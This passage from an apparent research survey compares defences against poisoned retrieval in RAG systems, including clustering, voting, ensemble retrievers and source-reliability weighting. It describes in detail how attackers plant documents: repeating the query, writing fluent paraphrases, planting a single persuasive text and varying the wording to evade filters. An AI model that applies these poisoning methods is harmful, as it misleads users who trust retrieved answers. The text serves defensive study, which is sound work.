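Clustering sorts documents into groups, but a defence must still decide which group, if any, the attacker planted. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use k-means clustering with two groups. The algorithm picks two centres, assigns each document's embedding to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. (An unrelated toolkit from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described in *TrustRAG* (2025), has the same name but is mainly concerned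 with useful retrieval and accurate citations.)

The defence then compares the documents within each group, using thresholds of 0.85 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Two planted texts usually share more phrasing than a planted text and an honest one, so this check protects honest documents that k-means has grouped with a planted one. On Natural Questions, with one planted document for every five retrieved, the check raised the share of honest documents kept from 55% to 86%.

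Kim and colleagues' system, RAGDefender, first estimates how many passages are planted and then chooses which to remove. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the list into two clusters and finds the five words that best characterise the retrieved passages. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of those words, its estimate is the size of the larger cluster. Otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. For questions that need several passages, the estimate is the number of passages whose mean and median similarity to the others both exceed the overall mean and median for the list.

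If the estimate is N, RAGDefender takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages and scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to. It then removes the N passages with the highest scores. In Case B, with an estimate of three, it selects three pairs. If the planted pages are the closest to one another, these are the three pairs formed by the planted pages, and RAGDefender removes all three pages.

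RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2% on Natural Questions with four planted passages for every honest one, while RobustRAG reduced it to 69%. RAGDefender makes no calls to a language model. Both of its stages mattered. With six planted passages for every honest one, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on 25% of questions when RAGDefender used only its first stage, 36% when it used only its second, and 3% when it used both.

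For single-passage questions, however, the estimate can never be zero, because the smaller of two clusters contains at least one passage. RAGDefender therefore removes at least one passage from every list, even if the list was not attacked. Kim and colleagues found almost no loss of clean accuracy, but each of their honest lists held only one passage with the answer, so there was no group of honest passages agreeing on the answer that RAGDefender could remove by mistake.

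GuardRAG, the system Jiao and colleagues built, removes nothing unless it finds a group of at least three documents. It retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-copies. To set the distance limit for clustering, it measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and places the limit in the middle of the largest gap between them.

For a question about an award won by Kasper Schmeichel's father, the five planted passages had nearest-neighbour distances of 0.32 to 0.36, and the other five had distances of 0.61 or more. The limit was 0.49, so the planted passages formed one group and the rest stayed separate. GuardRAG scores each group of three or more passages by multiplying its relevance to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness. It then removes the highest-scoring group.

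The comparison with voting matches the prediction in Case B. With five planted documents among ten candidates and GPT-4o as the reader, ReliabilityRAG's choice of the largest consistent set raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 46% on HotpotQA and from 23% to 40% on MS MARCO. With GuardRAG, the rates were 8% and 2%. ReliabilityRAG still helped Llama-2-13B, a weaker reader, reducing the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 77% to 48%.

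### Checking documents against other knowledge

After clustering, Zhou and colleagues have the language model write a short passage from its own knowledge, or state that it lacks the relevant information. The model compares this passage with the remaining documents, discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and combines the rest. It then answers from its own knowledge or from the combined documents, whichever it rates more reliable. The full process took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

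The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader and five retrieved documents.

| Documents planted | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering provided most of the protection against two or more planted documents, and the model's own knowledge provided most of it against one. But even without retrieval, the model answered 70% of these questions correctly, compared with 71% with unpoisoned retrieval and no defence.

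Li and colleagues ran the same defence with Qwen2.5-7B on questions that were much harder for the model, which answered only 15.5% correctly without documents. Adding the second stage lowered the attack success rate from 31.3% to 27.0%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 29.9% to 21.7%. A model's knowledge is unreliable for checking facts it never learned, and supplying such facts is one of the main reasons for using RAG.

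Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *SeCon-RAG* that clustering discards useful documents along with planted ones. Their first stage removes a document only if it lies too close to the centre of its cluster and also differs from a reference set of documents that people have checked. To check for this difference, a language model extracts the names, purpose and relationships in each document and compares them with those in the reference set, which had ten documents per dataset.

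The model then checks whether each retrieved document is consistent with the question, with the other retrieved documents and with its own knowledge. SeCon-RAG therefore counts closeness between documents against them in the first stage but counts agreement in their favor in the second. The second stage contributed more to the defense in the paper's tests. With Mistral-12B on HotpotQA and a poison rate of 100%, the attack success rate was 8% with both stages, 25% without the first and 56% without the second.

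Li and colleagues describe SeCon-RAG as splitting the documents into two clusters and keeping the more self-consistent one. Attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time against their version and 15.3% of the time against their own method, CoordGuard, which removes a tight group. The published SeCon-RAG algorithm instead removes documents that are too close to a cluster's centre, so the 40.7% is not a fair measure of it. The figure is still a useful measure of the opposite rule, keeping the more self-consistent cluster, which often consists of planted passages when several of them support one answer.

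### How CoordGuard finds a coordinated group

Two documents can be very similar but have little to do with the question, so CoordGuard measures how close documents are to each other together with how close they are to the question. It uses an embedding model, which can be different from the retriever's.

1. It computes the similarity S[i, j] between every two documents i and j, and the similarity s[i] between each document and the question.
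2. It gives each pair an affinity, equal to the pair's similarity times the smaller of the two question similarities:

W[i, j] = S[i, j] · min(s[i], s[j])

A pair therefore has a high affinity only if both documents are close to the question.

3. It normalises the affinities, because some questions return more similar documents than others:

Z[i, j] = (W[i, j] − median(W)) / (MAD(W) + ε)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an affinity from the median, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

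4. It links every pair whose Z is above 1. Documents joined by links, directly or through others, form a connected component. A document with no links belongs to no component and stays in the list.
5. It scores each component C of two or more documents:

Φ(C) = (average similarity within C) · (average similarity to the question) · log(1 + size of C)

The component with the highest score is the candidate for removal. In the always-filter mode, CoordGuard removes it whenever one exists. In the calibrated mode, CoordGuard does so only if the score exceeds a threshold set in advance from scores on questions with no planted documents. If the threshold is the 80th percentile of those scores, for example, about one clean question in five loses a component. Neither mode needs examples of attacks.

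### The bridge cases

For example, suppose the honest documents have a similarity of 0.80 to the question, the planted ones 0.90 and the irrelevant one 0.70.

| Case | Pairs | Similarity S | Affinity W | Normalised Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 honest–honest | 0.80 each | 0.64 | 1.75 |
| A | 3 honest–planted | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.75 or less |
| A | 4 with the irrelevant document | 0.65, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.46 | below 0 |
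| B | 3 planted–planted | 0.90 each | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| B | 1 honest–honest | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| B | 6 honest–planted | three at 0.70, two at 0.65, one at 0.60 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.48 | 0 or less |

In Case B, the median affinity is 0.56 and the MAD is 0.06. The three planted documents form one component, which scores 0.90 × 0.90 × log 4, or 1.12. The two honest documents form another, which scores 0.70. CoordGuard removes the three planted documents, whereas ReliabilityRAG would have kept only those three. With CoordGuard, the reader answers from the two honest pages, which give 1932.

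In Case A, the median is 0.50 and the MAD is 0.08. The three honest documents form the only component and score 0.89. The always-filter mode removes them and leaves the planted page and the irrelevant one, so the reader's only evidence points to 1937.

The calibrated mode could handle both cases with a threshold of 1.0, removing the planted group in Case B and leaving the list in Case A unchanged. The planted page in Case A would still reach the reader, which would have to deal with it. The example has a convenient gap between the two scores, but in real data the scores overlap.

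### What filtering gained and lost

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard on 1,000 Natural Questions queries, repeating the retrieval with four random seeds. They planted three differently worded passages per question, and the retriever returned five. The attack success rates count only questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top five.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
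|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues), clustering only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| CoordGuard, always-filter | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, calibrated | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The two voting methods share a row because they gave identical answers in this setup. Li and colleagues treated any two different short answers as contradictory, so the largest consistent set was the most common answer. The test therefore leaves out some of what ReliabilityRAG can do with longer answers. The low clean accuracy suggests that many lists held few useful honest passages, which would put any vote at a disadvantage.

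Always-filtering prevented most of the attacks but lost nearly 14 of the roughly 17 percentage points of accuracy that retrieval added. The reader could answer 15.5% of the questions without any documents. The calibrated mode, which used a different embedding model, kept almost all the clean accuracy but stopped fewer attacks. Its attack success rate was about the same as that of TrustRAG's clustering, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

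Always-filtering removed a component for almost as many clean questions (90%) as attacked ones (92%), taking out about half of the five passages on average. Giving the reader fewer passages might alone have weakened the attack, so Li and colleagues compared CoordGuard with other ways of removing the same number of passages. On the questions where a component formed, the attack succeeded 13.8% of the time with CoordGuard, 46.9% when they removed passages at random and 57.1% when they removed the least relevant ones. Choosing the component by size or by relevance alone worked about as well as using the full score. The benefit therefore comes from removing a close group, and the exact formula matters much less.

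The result held when the planted passages were in the searchable corpus instead of being added to the list of candidates. In this setting, always-filtering reduced the attack success rate from 51.3% to 17.8%. It also reduced the rate on HotpotQA from 73.5% to 30.9%, with a loss of only 1.6 points in clean accuracy.

### Why removing the planted passages often leaves a wrong answer

Blocking the attacker's answer doesn't always lead to the correct one. Li and colleagues looked at the questions on which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer. When filtering was always applied, the reader answered 21.0% of these questions correctly, still gave the attacker's answer to 12.2%, declined to answer 6.0%, and gave a different wrong answer to the remaining 60.8%.

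When the filter removes three of five passages, the reader may be left with two that don't contain the answer. A close group can also include honest passages, and the filter then removes evidence for the right answer too. In the test, the reader was instructed to give a short answer, so it often produced another plausible name or date.

Li and colleagues then refilled the empty places with the most relevant passages from lower in the search results. Correct answers rose from 21.0% to 40.2%, and the attacker's answers fell to 8.3%. Refilling with random passages from the same source gave only 23.7% correct answers, so the relevance of the new passages mattered. On clean questions where the filter had removed an honest group, refilling raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9%, above the undefended system's 21.9%.

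These gains depend on where the new passages come from. In the main refill test, the planted passages were never in the searchable corpus, so the lower-ranked results were certain to be clean. Refilling still helped when the planted passages were in the corpus. But when Li and colleagues put the removed group among the candidates for refilling, choosing by relevance brought the planted passages back. An earlier version that kept one member of the suspicious group and refilled the rest had an attack success rate of about 45%.

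GuardRAG also benefits from extra passages, but it retrieves them before filtering. With Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA and three planted documents, accuracy under attack was 60% when GuardRAG filtered five passages and 86% when it filtered ten.

### A planted document without companions

Filters that look for close agreement work poorly against a single planted document, because it has no other planted document to resemble. The effect is clearest in TrustRAG's clustering, whose F1 score for identifying planted documents on Natural Questions was 84.9 out of 100 when there were two and 3.1 when there was one. An F1 score falls if the filter misses planted documents or removes honest ones. Clustering is TrustRAG's first stage, and Zhou and colleagues intended it to leave a lone planted document for the second. With GPT-4o, clustering alone reduced the attack success rate only from 39% to 35%. GuardRAG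 has the same limitation because it needs a group of three, as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge.

To measure this for CoordGuard, Li and colleagues kept the question and the honest passages fixed and varied the number of planted passages. With two or three planted passages, always-filtering reduced the attack success rate from more than 54% to 8% or less. With one, it reduced the rate from 48.4% to 21.3%. CoordGuard should not detect a lone document, so presumably the planted passage was sometimes similar enough to the honest ones to be grouped with them, and CoordGuard removed the whole group.

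An attacker can therefore avoid these defences by planting a single persuasive document, as CorruptRAG does with a text that presents the correct answer as outdated. The attacker can also plant several documents written so that they do not cluster, and a later section examines how well this works.

### Honest documents that resemble one another

Several accurate encyclopedia entries about the same town will be close to the question and to one another, just as planted ones are. Jiao and colleagues describe a case where GuardRAG failed for this reason. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, the retriever returned five planted passages giving Montgomery County, four accurate ones giving Lehigh County, and a page of apartment listings. GuardRAG put the planted and accurate passages in one group and removed all nine. The language model, left with only the apartment listings,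 still gave the right county, probably from its training.

They also tested lists with no planted documents. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, GuardRAG's accuracy stayed at 90%, because it drops near-copies before clustering. When they added paraphrases of correct passages instead, GuardRAG removed 36% of the honest documents and its accuracy fell to 72%.

CoordGuard's accuracy losses on Natural Questions have a similar cause. For 80% of the clean questions on which it lowered accuracy, the only supporting passages were in the group it removed. HotpotQA spreads its evidence across different articles, which may explain why CoordGuard lost so little accuracy there. GRADA, which favours documents that resemble one another, lost much more on the same dataset.

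No choice of threshold removes this problem. Across the seven embedding models Li and colleagues tried, a randomly chosen attacked question had a higher CoordGuard score than a randomly chosen clean one only 66% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They describe the method as a check for coordination rather than truth, and recommend combining it with information about each document's source and checks of its claims.

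## The view that several different retrievers are harder to fool than one

Voting and clustering both start from a list of documents that a retriever has already returned. An ensemble retriever is meant to keep planted documents off that list by combining the rankings of several retrievers that score documents in different ways.

Every encoder gives some strings of words an embedding close to those of many questions, although a person would see no connection between them. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can search for such strings. An encoder trained on other data has different flaws of this kind, and BM25 doesn't use embeddings, so the attacker has to work for a high place in each ranking separately. An honest page about the opening of a bridge should do fairly well in any reasonable ranking for questions on that subject, without extra work by its author.

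*TRIS* (2026) applies the same idea as a second check. Its filter computes new embeddings for the retrieved documents with a different model from the retriever's, then drops any documents outside the majority cluster. In Case B of the bridge example, the planted pages are the majority, so the filter could remove the genuine ones.

### How far attacks carry over to other retrievers

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for ensembles in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. They optimised 50 short documents against each of eight dense retrievers and counted how often at least one reached the top 20 for new questions. The documents optimised against Contriever succeeded on 89.3% to 99.5% of questions, depending on the dataset. The attack never succeeded against one newer retriever, built on a large language model.

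They then moved each set of documents into the other retrievers' collections. The success rate was below 1% for every pair of retrievers on all three datasets, even when Contriever was the target. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), which repeated the attack of Zhong and colleagues, also found that the planted texts transferred poorly.

But these documents were nearly meaningless 50-token strings, each meant to match many questions. Fluent text aimed at one question transfers much better to other retrievers. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, trained a language model to paraphrase irrelevant documents so that Contriever would return them for a chosen question. On Natural Questions, Contriever returned at least one planted document for 91% of questions. Three other retrievers, not used in the training, did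 so for 70% to 81%. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, also report that their attack succeeded almost as often against retrievers they had not optimised for.

I think the two sets of results are consistent, because nonsense text depends on the quirks of one encoder, while fluent text on the right subject has the relevance that every retriever is built to find. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also warn that an attacker could first train an imitation of the target retriever and optimise against that, but they did not test this attack.

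### Reciprocal rank fusion

An ensemble needs a rule for merging its lists. Adding the raw scores doesn't work, because a BM25 score has no upper limit and a cosine similarity can't exceed one. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a rule that ignores the scores and uses only the ranks. They found that the merged ranking was consistently better than that of any single system. The usual version is

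RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

where the sum runs over the lists that contain document d. A document missing from a list gets nothing for it. Suppose a system merges a dense ranking with a BM25 ranking:

| Document | Dense rank | BM25 rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, tuned to the dense retriever | 1 | absent | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Honest | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| Planted, repeats the question | 1 | 1 | 1/61 + 1/61 = 0.0328 |

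The first planted document scores about half as much as the honest one, even though it ranks first in the dense list. The constant 60 keeps the scores for different ranks close together (first place scores 0.0164 and tenth place 0.0143), so appearing in both lists raises a document's score far more than ranking first in one. Any document ranked 61st or better in both lists beats a document that is first in one and absent from the other.

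Merging the lists only helps if honest documents appear in both. If the lists have no document in common, the planted document that leads the dense list ties for first place in the merged one. To keep it out of a top five, at least five documents have to outrank it. An honest page that describes the bridge's "inauguration" might do well in the dense list but be missing from the BM25 list, so it would score no higher than the planted page.

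The last row of the table shows the bigger problem. A poisoned document that ranks first in both lists gets the highest score the formula can give, so no clean document can outrank it.

### Semantic Chameleon

The strongest result in favour of mixing retrievers comes from Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*. His hybrid adds scores instead of ranks, after rescaling both sets to run from 0 to 1 for each question:

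score(q, d) = α · v(q, d) + (1 − α) · b(q, d)

Here v is the rescaled dense score, b is the rescaled BM25 score, and α is the weight on v. When α is 1, BM25 has no effect.

The corpus was 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack used two documents, one mostly ordinary and the other containing harmful instructions, both optimised to be close to chosen texts in the embedding space. Thornton counted an attack as retrieved only if both documents reached the top five. He also recorded whether the pair stayed hidden, which meant appearing for fewer than 30% of unrelated, harmless questions.

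| Attack optimised for | Retrieval | Corpus | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Dense only | Security, full | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid | Security, full | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | Hybrid | Security, 2,000 documents | 100% | 20% to 44% |
| Embeddings | Dense only | Wikipedia, 2,000 documents | 100% | 0% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid | Wikipedia, 2,000 documents | 100% | 0% |

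As the first two rows show, adding BM25 blocked all 50 attacks, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With only 50 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the fall from 38% is far too large to be chance. Thornton explains that the optimisation brought the documents closer in meaning to the query without supplying the exact words that BM25 matches. Adding keywords afterwards didn't make the attack succeed in any of 25 configurations. An attack counted as successful only if both of its documents were retrieved, so one of them may still have reached the reader in some cases. With dense retrieval alone, at least one did so in 72% of attacks.

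The third row is less encouraging than Thornton makes it sound. He writes that a hybrid still makes the attack harder for someone who targets both retrievers, and compares a success rate of 20% to 44% with the 38% for dense retrieval. But the 38% counts all pairs that were retrieved, while the 20% to 44% counts only pairs that were both retrieved and hidden. Counting all retrieved pairs, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against dense retrieval and 100% against the hybrid. Counting only those that were also hidden, the rates were 6% and 20% to 44%. Neither comparison is quite fair to the hybrid, because it was tested on a smaller corpus, with about one thirty-fourth as many documents to compete with the planted ones. Without a test of the same attack against dense retrieval on that corpus, the experiment doesn't show whether the hybrid made the attack any harder.

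Thornton recommends giving BM25 at least half of the weight, but the attack on both retrievers worked best at those settings. It got 36% of pairs retrieved and hidden at α = 0.5 and 44% at α = 0.3, compared with 20% at α = 0.7.

On Wikipedia, the hybrid returned every planted pair, although Thornton had optimised them for embeddings alone. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also turned up for nearly every harmless test question. An administrator would notice them more easily as a result, but they would still reach the reader.

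### When the planted document repeats the question

An attacker can do well in both rankings without optimising anything, by copying the question into a planted document. The document then contains the words that BM25 counts, and its embedding is close to the question's. Sung and colleagues tested this case with five planted documents per query, each repeating the query and adding irrelevant instructions. They used two collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine).

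In the table, exposure is the share of queries for which at least one planted document reached the top ten. Ranking quality is a standard 0-to-1 measure of how close the relevant documents are to the top when nothing is poisoned. The hybrid used reciprocal rank fusion, with the constant 60, to merge BM25 with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that finds themes in word counts. BGE-small is a modern dense retriever.

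| Retriever | SciFact quality | SciFact exposure | NFCorpus quality | NFCorpus exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 | 100% | 0.308 | 87.6% |
| LSA | 0.295 | 100% | 0.221 | 82.4% |
| Hybrid of BM25 and LSA | 0.465 | 100% | 0.267 | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 0.713 | 100% | 0.345 | 98.8% |

On NFCorpus, the hybrid was more exposed than either retriever alone. A planted document that ranked high in only one retriever's list could still enter the merged top ten, so adding the second retriever sometimes helped the attacker. Cutting the number of planted documents from five to one barely reduced the hybrid's exposure, which was still 100% on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus.

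For BM25, the repeated query caused nearly all of the damage. The text added after it made almost no difference, and harmless text in its place had much the same effect.

This is a hard but incomplete test of the ensemble view. BM25 and LSA both work from word counts, so they differ less from each other than BM25 does from a neural encoder. Sung and colleagues did not combine BM25 with BGE-small, but each was so exposed separately that merging them seems unlikely to have kept these documents out. The study also covers only retrieval. The hybrid still found a relevant document for 54.7% of the attacked SciFact queries, and a good reader model might have used it.

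Sung and colleagues tested a defense that rejects any document containing nearly all of the query's words. It reduced the hybrid's exposure to zero on both collections, but on NFCorpus it also halved the ranking quality for ordinary searches, from 0.267 to 0.134. An attacker who used only four of the query's words still had an exposure of 78% on SciFact.

### What mixing costs

On both collections, the hybrid did worse than BM25 alone on ordinary searches because LSA, the weaker retriever, pulled the ranking down. The same can happen when BM25 is the weaker one. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) combined BM25 with seven dense retrievers on a set of difficult searches. Adding BM25 improved the mid-range retrievers but could harm the best ones, since it promoted documents that shared words with the query and had little to do with its meaning.

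*RAGuard* (2026), one of several defences with that name, gives a more extreme case. Its keyword retriever returned only 7% of the relevant documents in its top five results, compared with 28% for its dense retriever. The paper therefore rejects the keyword retriever as an alternative, and adds that attackers facing a hybrid would write documents to target both retrievers. Thornton did not measure how his hybrid affected ordinary searches, so any loss in retrieval quality is unknown.

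### Several views of one document

RAGPart, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, creates a kind of ensemble from a single dense retriever. It relies on the fact that a fragment of an unpoisoned document usually has an embedding close to that of the whole document. Text added to make a document rank higher may affect only some of its fragments.

1. The system cuts every document in the corpus into N fragments and computes an embedding for each.
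2. It takes every combination of k fragments and averages their embeddings. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document gets ten averaged embeddings.
3. It searches the corpus once with each set of averages, which gives ten lists of results.
4. It keeps the documents that appear in the most lists.

Averaging after the encoder has run is essential. Suppose the attacker's text affects two of the five fragments. Nine of the ten combinations then include at least one affected fragment. If the system joined the fragments as text before computing the embedding, one might be enough to corrupt the whole combination. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that an average can absorb one bad fragment but not two. On that assumption the attacker controls only three of the ten:

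10 − 1 − (2 × 3) = 3

The 1 is the combination with no affected fragment, and the 2 × 3 are the combinations with exactly one. If the attacker's text affects three fragments, the attacker's count rises to seven combinations, which is a majority.

The table shows results on Natural Questions, with N = 5 and k = 3, against the fluent paraphrases that transferred well between retrievers. Each figure is the share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one document of that kind.

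| Retriever | Planted, no defence | Planted, RAGPart | Relevant, no defence | Relevant, RAGPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 78% | 54% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 55% | 18% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 94% | 76% |
| GTE Large | 70% | 5% | 69% | 49% |

The protection is impressive, but I disagree with Pathmanathan and colleagues that the method preserves the retriever's usefulness. Performance on ordinary searches fell by 18 to 37 percentage points, and ANCE found a relevant document for fewer than one question in five.

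The attack in these tests also favours the defence, because it disguises an irrelevant document as a relevant one. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that RAGPart can't stop a document such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which is on topic throughout. Every fragment of it is close to the question, so averaging does not dilute the match. PoisonedRAG's false statements are of this type, and many of them ranked high without any added text.

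### Different wording is not a different source

Search systems have other ways to make a list more varied. The best known is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It builds the list one document at a time, and each time picks the one with the highest

MMR(d) = λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

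where the maximum is over the documents s already chosen. The first term rewards relevance to the question, and the second penalises repetition. The purpose is to save the user from reading the same thing twice.

In Case B, with the similarities used earlier (0.90 between each planted page and the question, 0.80 for the honest pages) and λ at 0.7, MMR picks a planted page first, because nothing has been chosen yet and only relevance counts. For the second place, another planted page with a similarity of 0.90 to the first scores 0.63 − 0.27 = 0.36. An honest page with a similarity of 0.65 to the first scores 0.56 − 0.195 = 0.365 and narrowly wins. But if the attacker rewords the second planted page so that its similarity to the first drops to 0.80, its score rises to 0.39 and it beats the honest page, so varying the wording helps an attacker against MMR.

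Sung and colleagues applied MMR to the hybrid's top 50 candidates, also with λ at 0.7. Exposure didn't change on either collection, but ranking quality under attack improved a little, from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact.

Removing duplicates has a similar limit. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) tests removing exact copies from the corpus to defend against attackers who plant the same text many times. This is a sensible precaution that also stops one news agency story on forty websites from counting forty times. But one person can produce five different pages with a language model, as PoisonedRAG did, and *Divide and Doubt* (2026) goes further by deliberately varying the style and wording of a set of planted documents. To tell whether five pages come from five independent publishers, a system needs information about their origin that the text alone doesn't contain.

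### Independent failures and separate collections

The benefit of a second retriever depends first on whether both retrievers fail on the same documents. Suppose a planted document can reach the top ten of each retriever for half of the questions, and the system accepts only documents that appear in both top tens. The attacker succeeds on a quarter of the questions if the failures are independent, but on half if both retrievers fail on the same questions, in which case the second retriever adds no protection.

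Retrievers seem to fail almost independently on strings optimised against one encoder, but largely together on text that repeats the question or makes a false statement about its subject. Reciprocal rank fusion is also more lenient than the rule in this example. On NFCorpus, exposure would have been about 72% (0.876 × 0.824) if failures were independent and a poisoned document had to reach both top tens, but the actual hybrid's exposure was 91%.

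In all of these experiments, the retrievers searched the same collection, so one planted document was a candidate in every ranking. If one retriever searches the public web and another searches a library's engineering records, the attacker has to plant documents in both collections for them to appear in both rankings.

When the retrievers search separate collections, however, no document can appear in two lists. Each document's score comes from only one list, so reciprocal rank fusion takes documents from the lists in turn. An attacker who fills the top of the web list would get five of the ten merged places, or three or four if there were three collections and only one was poisoned. The ensemble no longer checks whether a document ranks well under different scoring methods, but it limits the share of poisoned documents, and a vote among the documents could then succeed. That limit holds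 only if the collections are really separate. If the library's records were copied from the same web pages, one planted page could end up in both.

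## The view that sources should be weighed by reliability and independence

If one person wrote all three pages that give 1937, they count as one source, even if they appear on different websites. On this view, voting and clustering are wrong to rely on the number of documents. A defence should instead take into account who published each document, how often that publisher has been right, and whether it found the answer independently or took it from someone else.

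Historians and journalists already weigh sources by reliability and independence. They would trust a harbour authority's records over a handful of travel blogs on the year a bridge opened. A system that did the same could accept a minority answer when the sources behind it were more reliable. It would also not need to delete honest pages for resembling one another. An attacker would have to build a reputation before planting anything, which takes much longer than writing five pages.

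Errors spread from site to site. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

### When agreement counts as evidence

The mathematical argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

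Copying violates the independence condition. If 100 of those 101 voters copy the first one, the majority is right exactly when the first voter is, which is 60% of the time.

Voters who don't copy each other can also be right or wrong together because they share evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent because no voter influenced another. Three writers who never met but all consulted the same misprinted guidebook will give the same wrong year, which may be what happened in Case C.

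The other condition can fail too. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A group of websites may be right about most things but mostly wrong about the one question an attacker has targeted.

### Log-odds weights and Case B

Condorcet's theorem gives every voter one vote, but some sources are better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for independent voters choosing between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. Each voter's weight should be proportional to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

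w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the voter is right. A voter that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. Each voter's weight depends only on its own reliability.

One of their examples has the same numbers as Case B, with two voters of reliability 0.9 and three of 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, one of the best voters alone is right 90.0% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The weighted vote follows the two more reliable voters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

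In Case B, the two honest pages agree on 1932. The table shows the total weights under different assumptions about the three planted pages. The last column gives the probability that 1932 is right, calculated from the difference between the totals and assuming only two possible years.

| The three planted pages | Total for 1932 | Total for 1937 | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, reliability 0.6 | 4.39 | 1.22 | 96% |
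| Independent, reliability 0.8 | 4.39 | 4.16 | 56% |
| Copies of one source, reliability 0.6 | 4.39 | 0.41 | 98% |
| Copies of one source, reliability 0.8 | 4.39 | 1.39 | 95% |

If the planted pages come from sites with a poor record, they lose easily even though they are the majority. If their sites have a reliability of 0.8, as plenty of ordinary websites might, the two answers have nearly even chances of winning. Treating the three planted pages as one source restores the correct answer. Shapley and Grofman recommend this approach whenever voters' choices are correlated, with voters sorted into blocs and each bloc treated as a single voter weighted by its reliability.

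The calculation assumes that somebody already knows how reliable each source is and which ones belong together. A working system has to estimate both.

### Estimating reliability from the claims themselves

Database researchers studied this problem, known as truth discovery, well before RAG existed. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, starts by giving every source the same trust score. It calculates its confidence that each claim is true from the trust scores of the sources that make it, then resets each source's trust score to the average confidence of that source's claims. It repeats these two steps until the scores settle. A site that makes many well-supported claims gains trust, which raises the confidence of its other claims.

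In its basic form, the confidence in a claim is the probability that at least one of its sources is right:

confidence = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) … (1 − tₘ)

where t₁ to tₘ are the trust values of the m sources making the claim. This formula takes no account of sources that disagree. In Case B, two sites with a trust of 0.9 give 1932 a confidence of 0.99, and three with a trust of 0.8 give 1937 a confidence of 0.992, although at most one of the years can be right. Yin and colleagues noticed that the confidence came out too high and reduced it with a fixed dampening factor.

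Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), object that a fixed factor doesn't separate copies from independent sources. In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. One source is right about all five. Another makes mistakes, and two more copy it. A simple vote gets three of the five scientists wrong, and TruthFinder rates everything in the copied source as true. The copies make that source look well supported, which raises the trust placed in it and gives its errors more weight.

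### Catching copies by their shared mistakes

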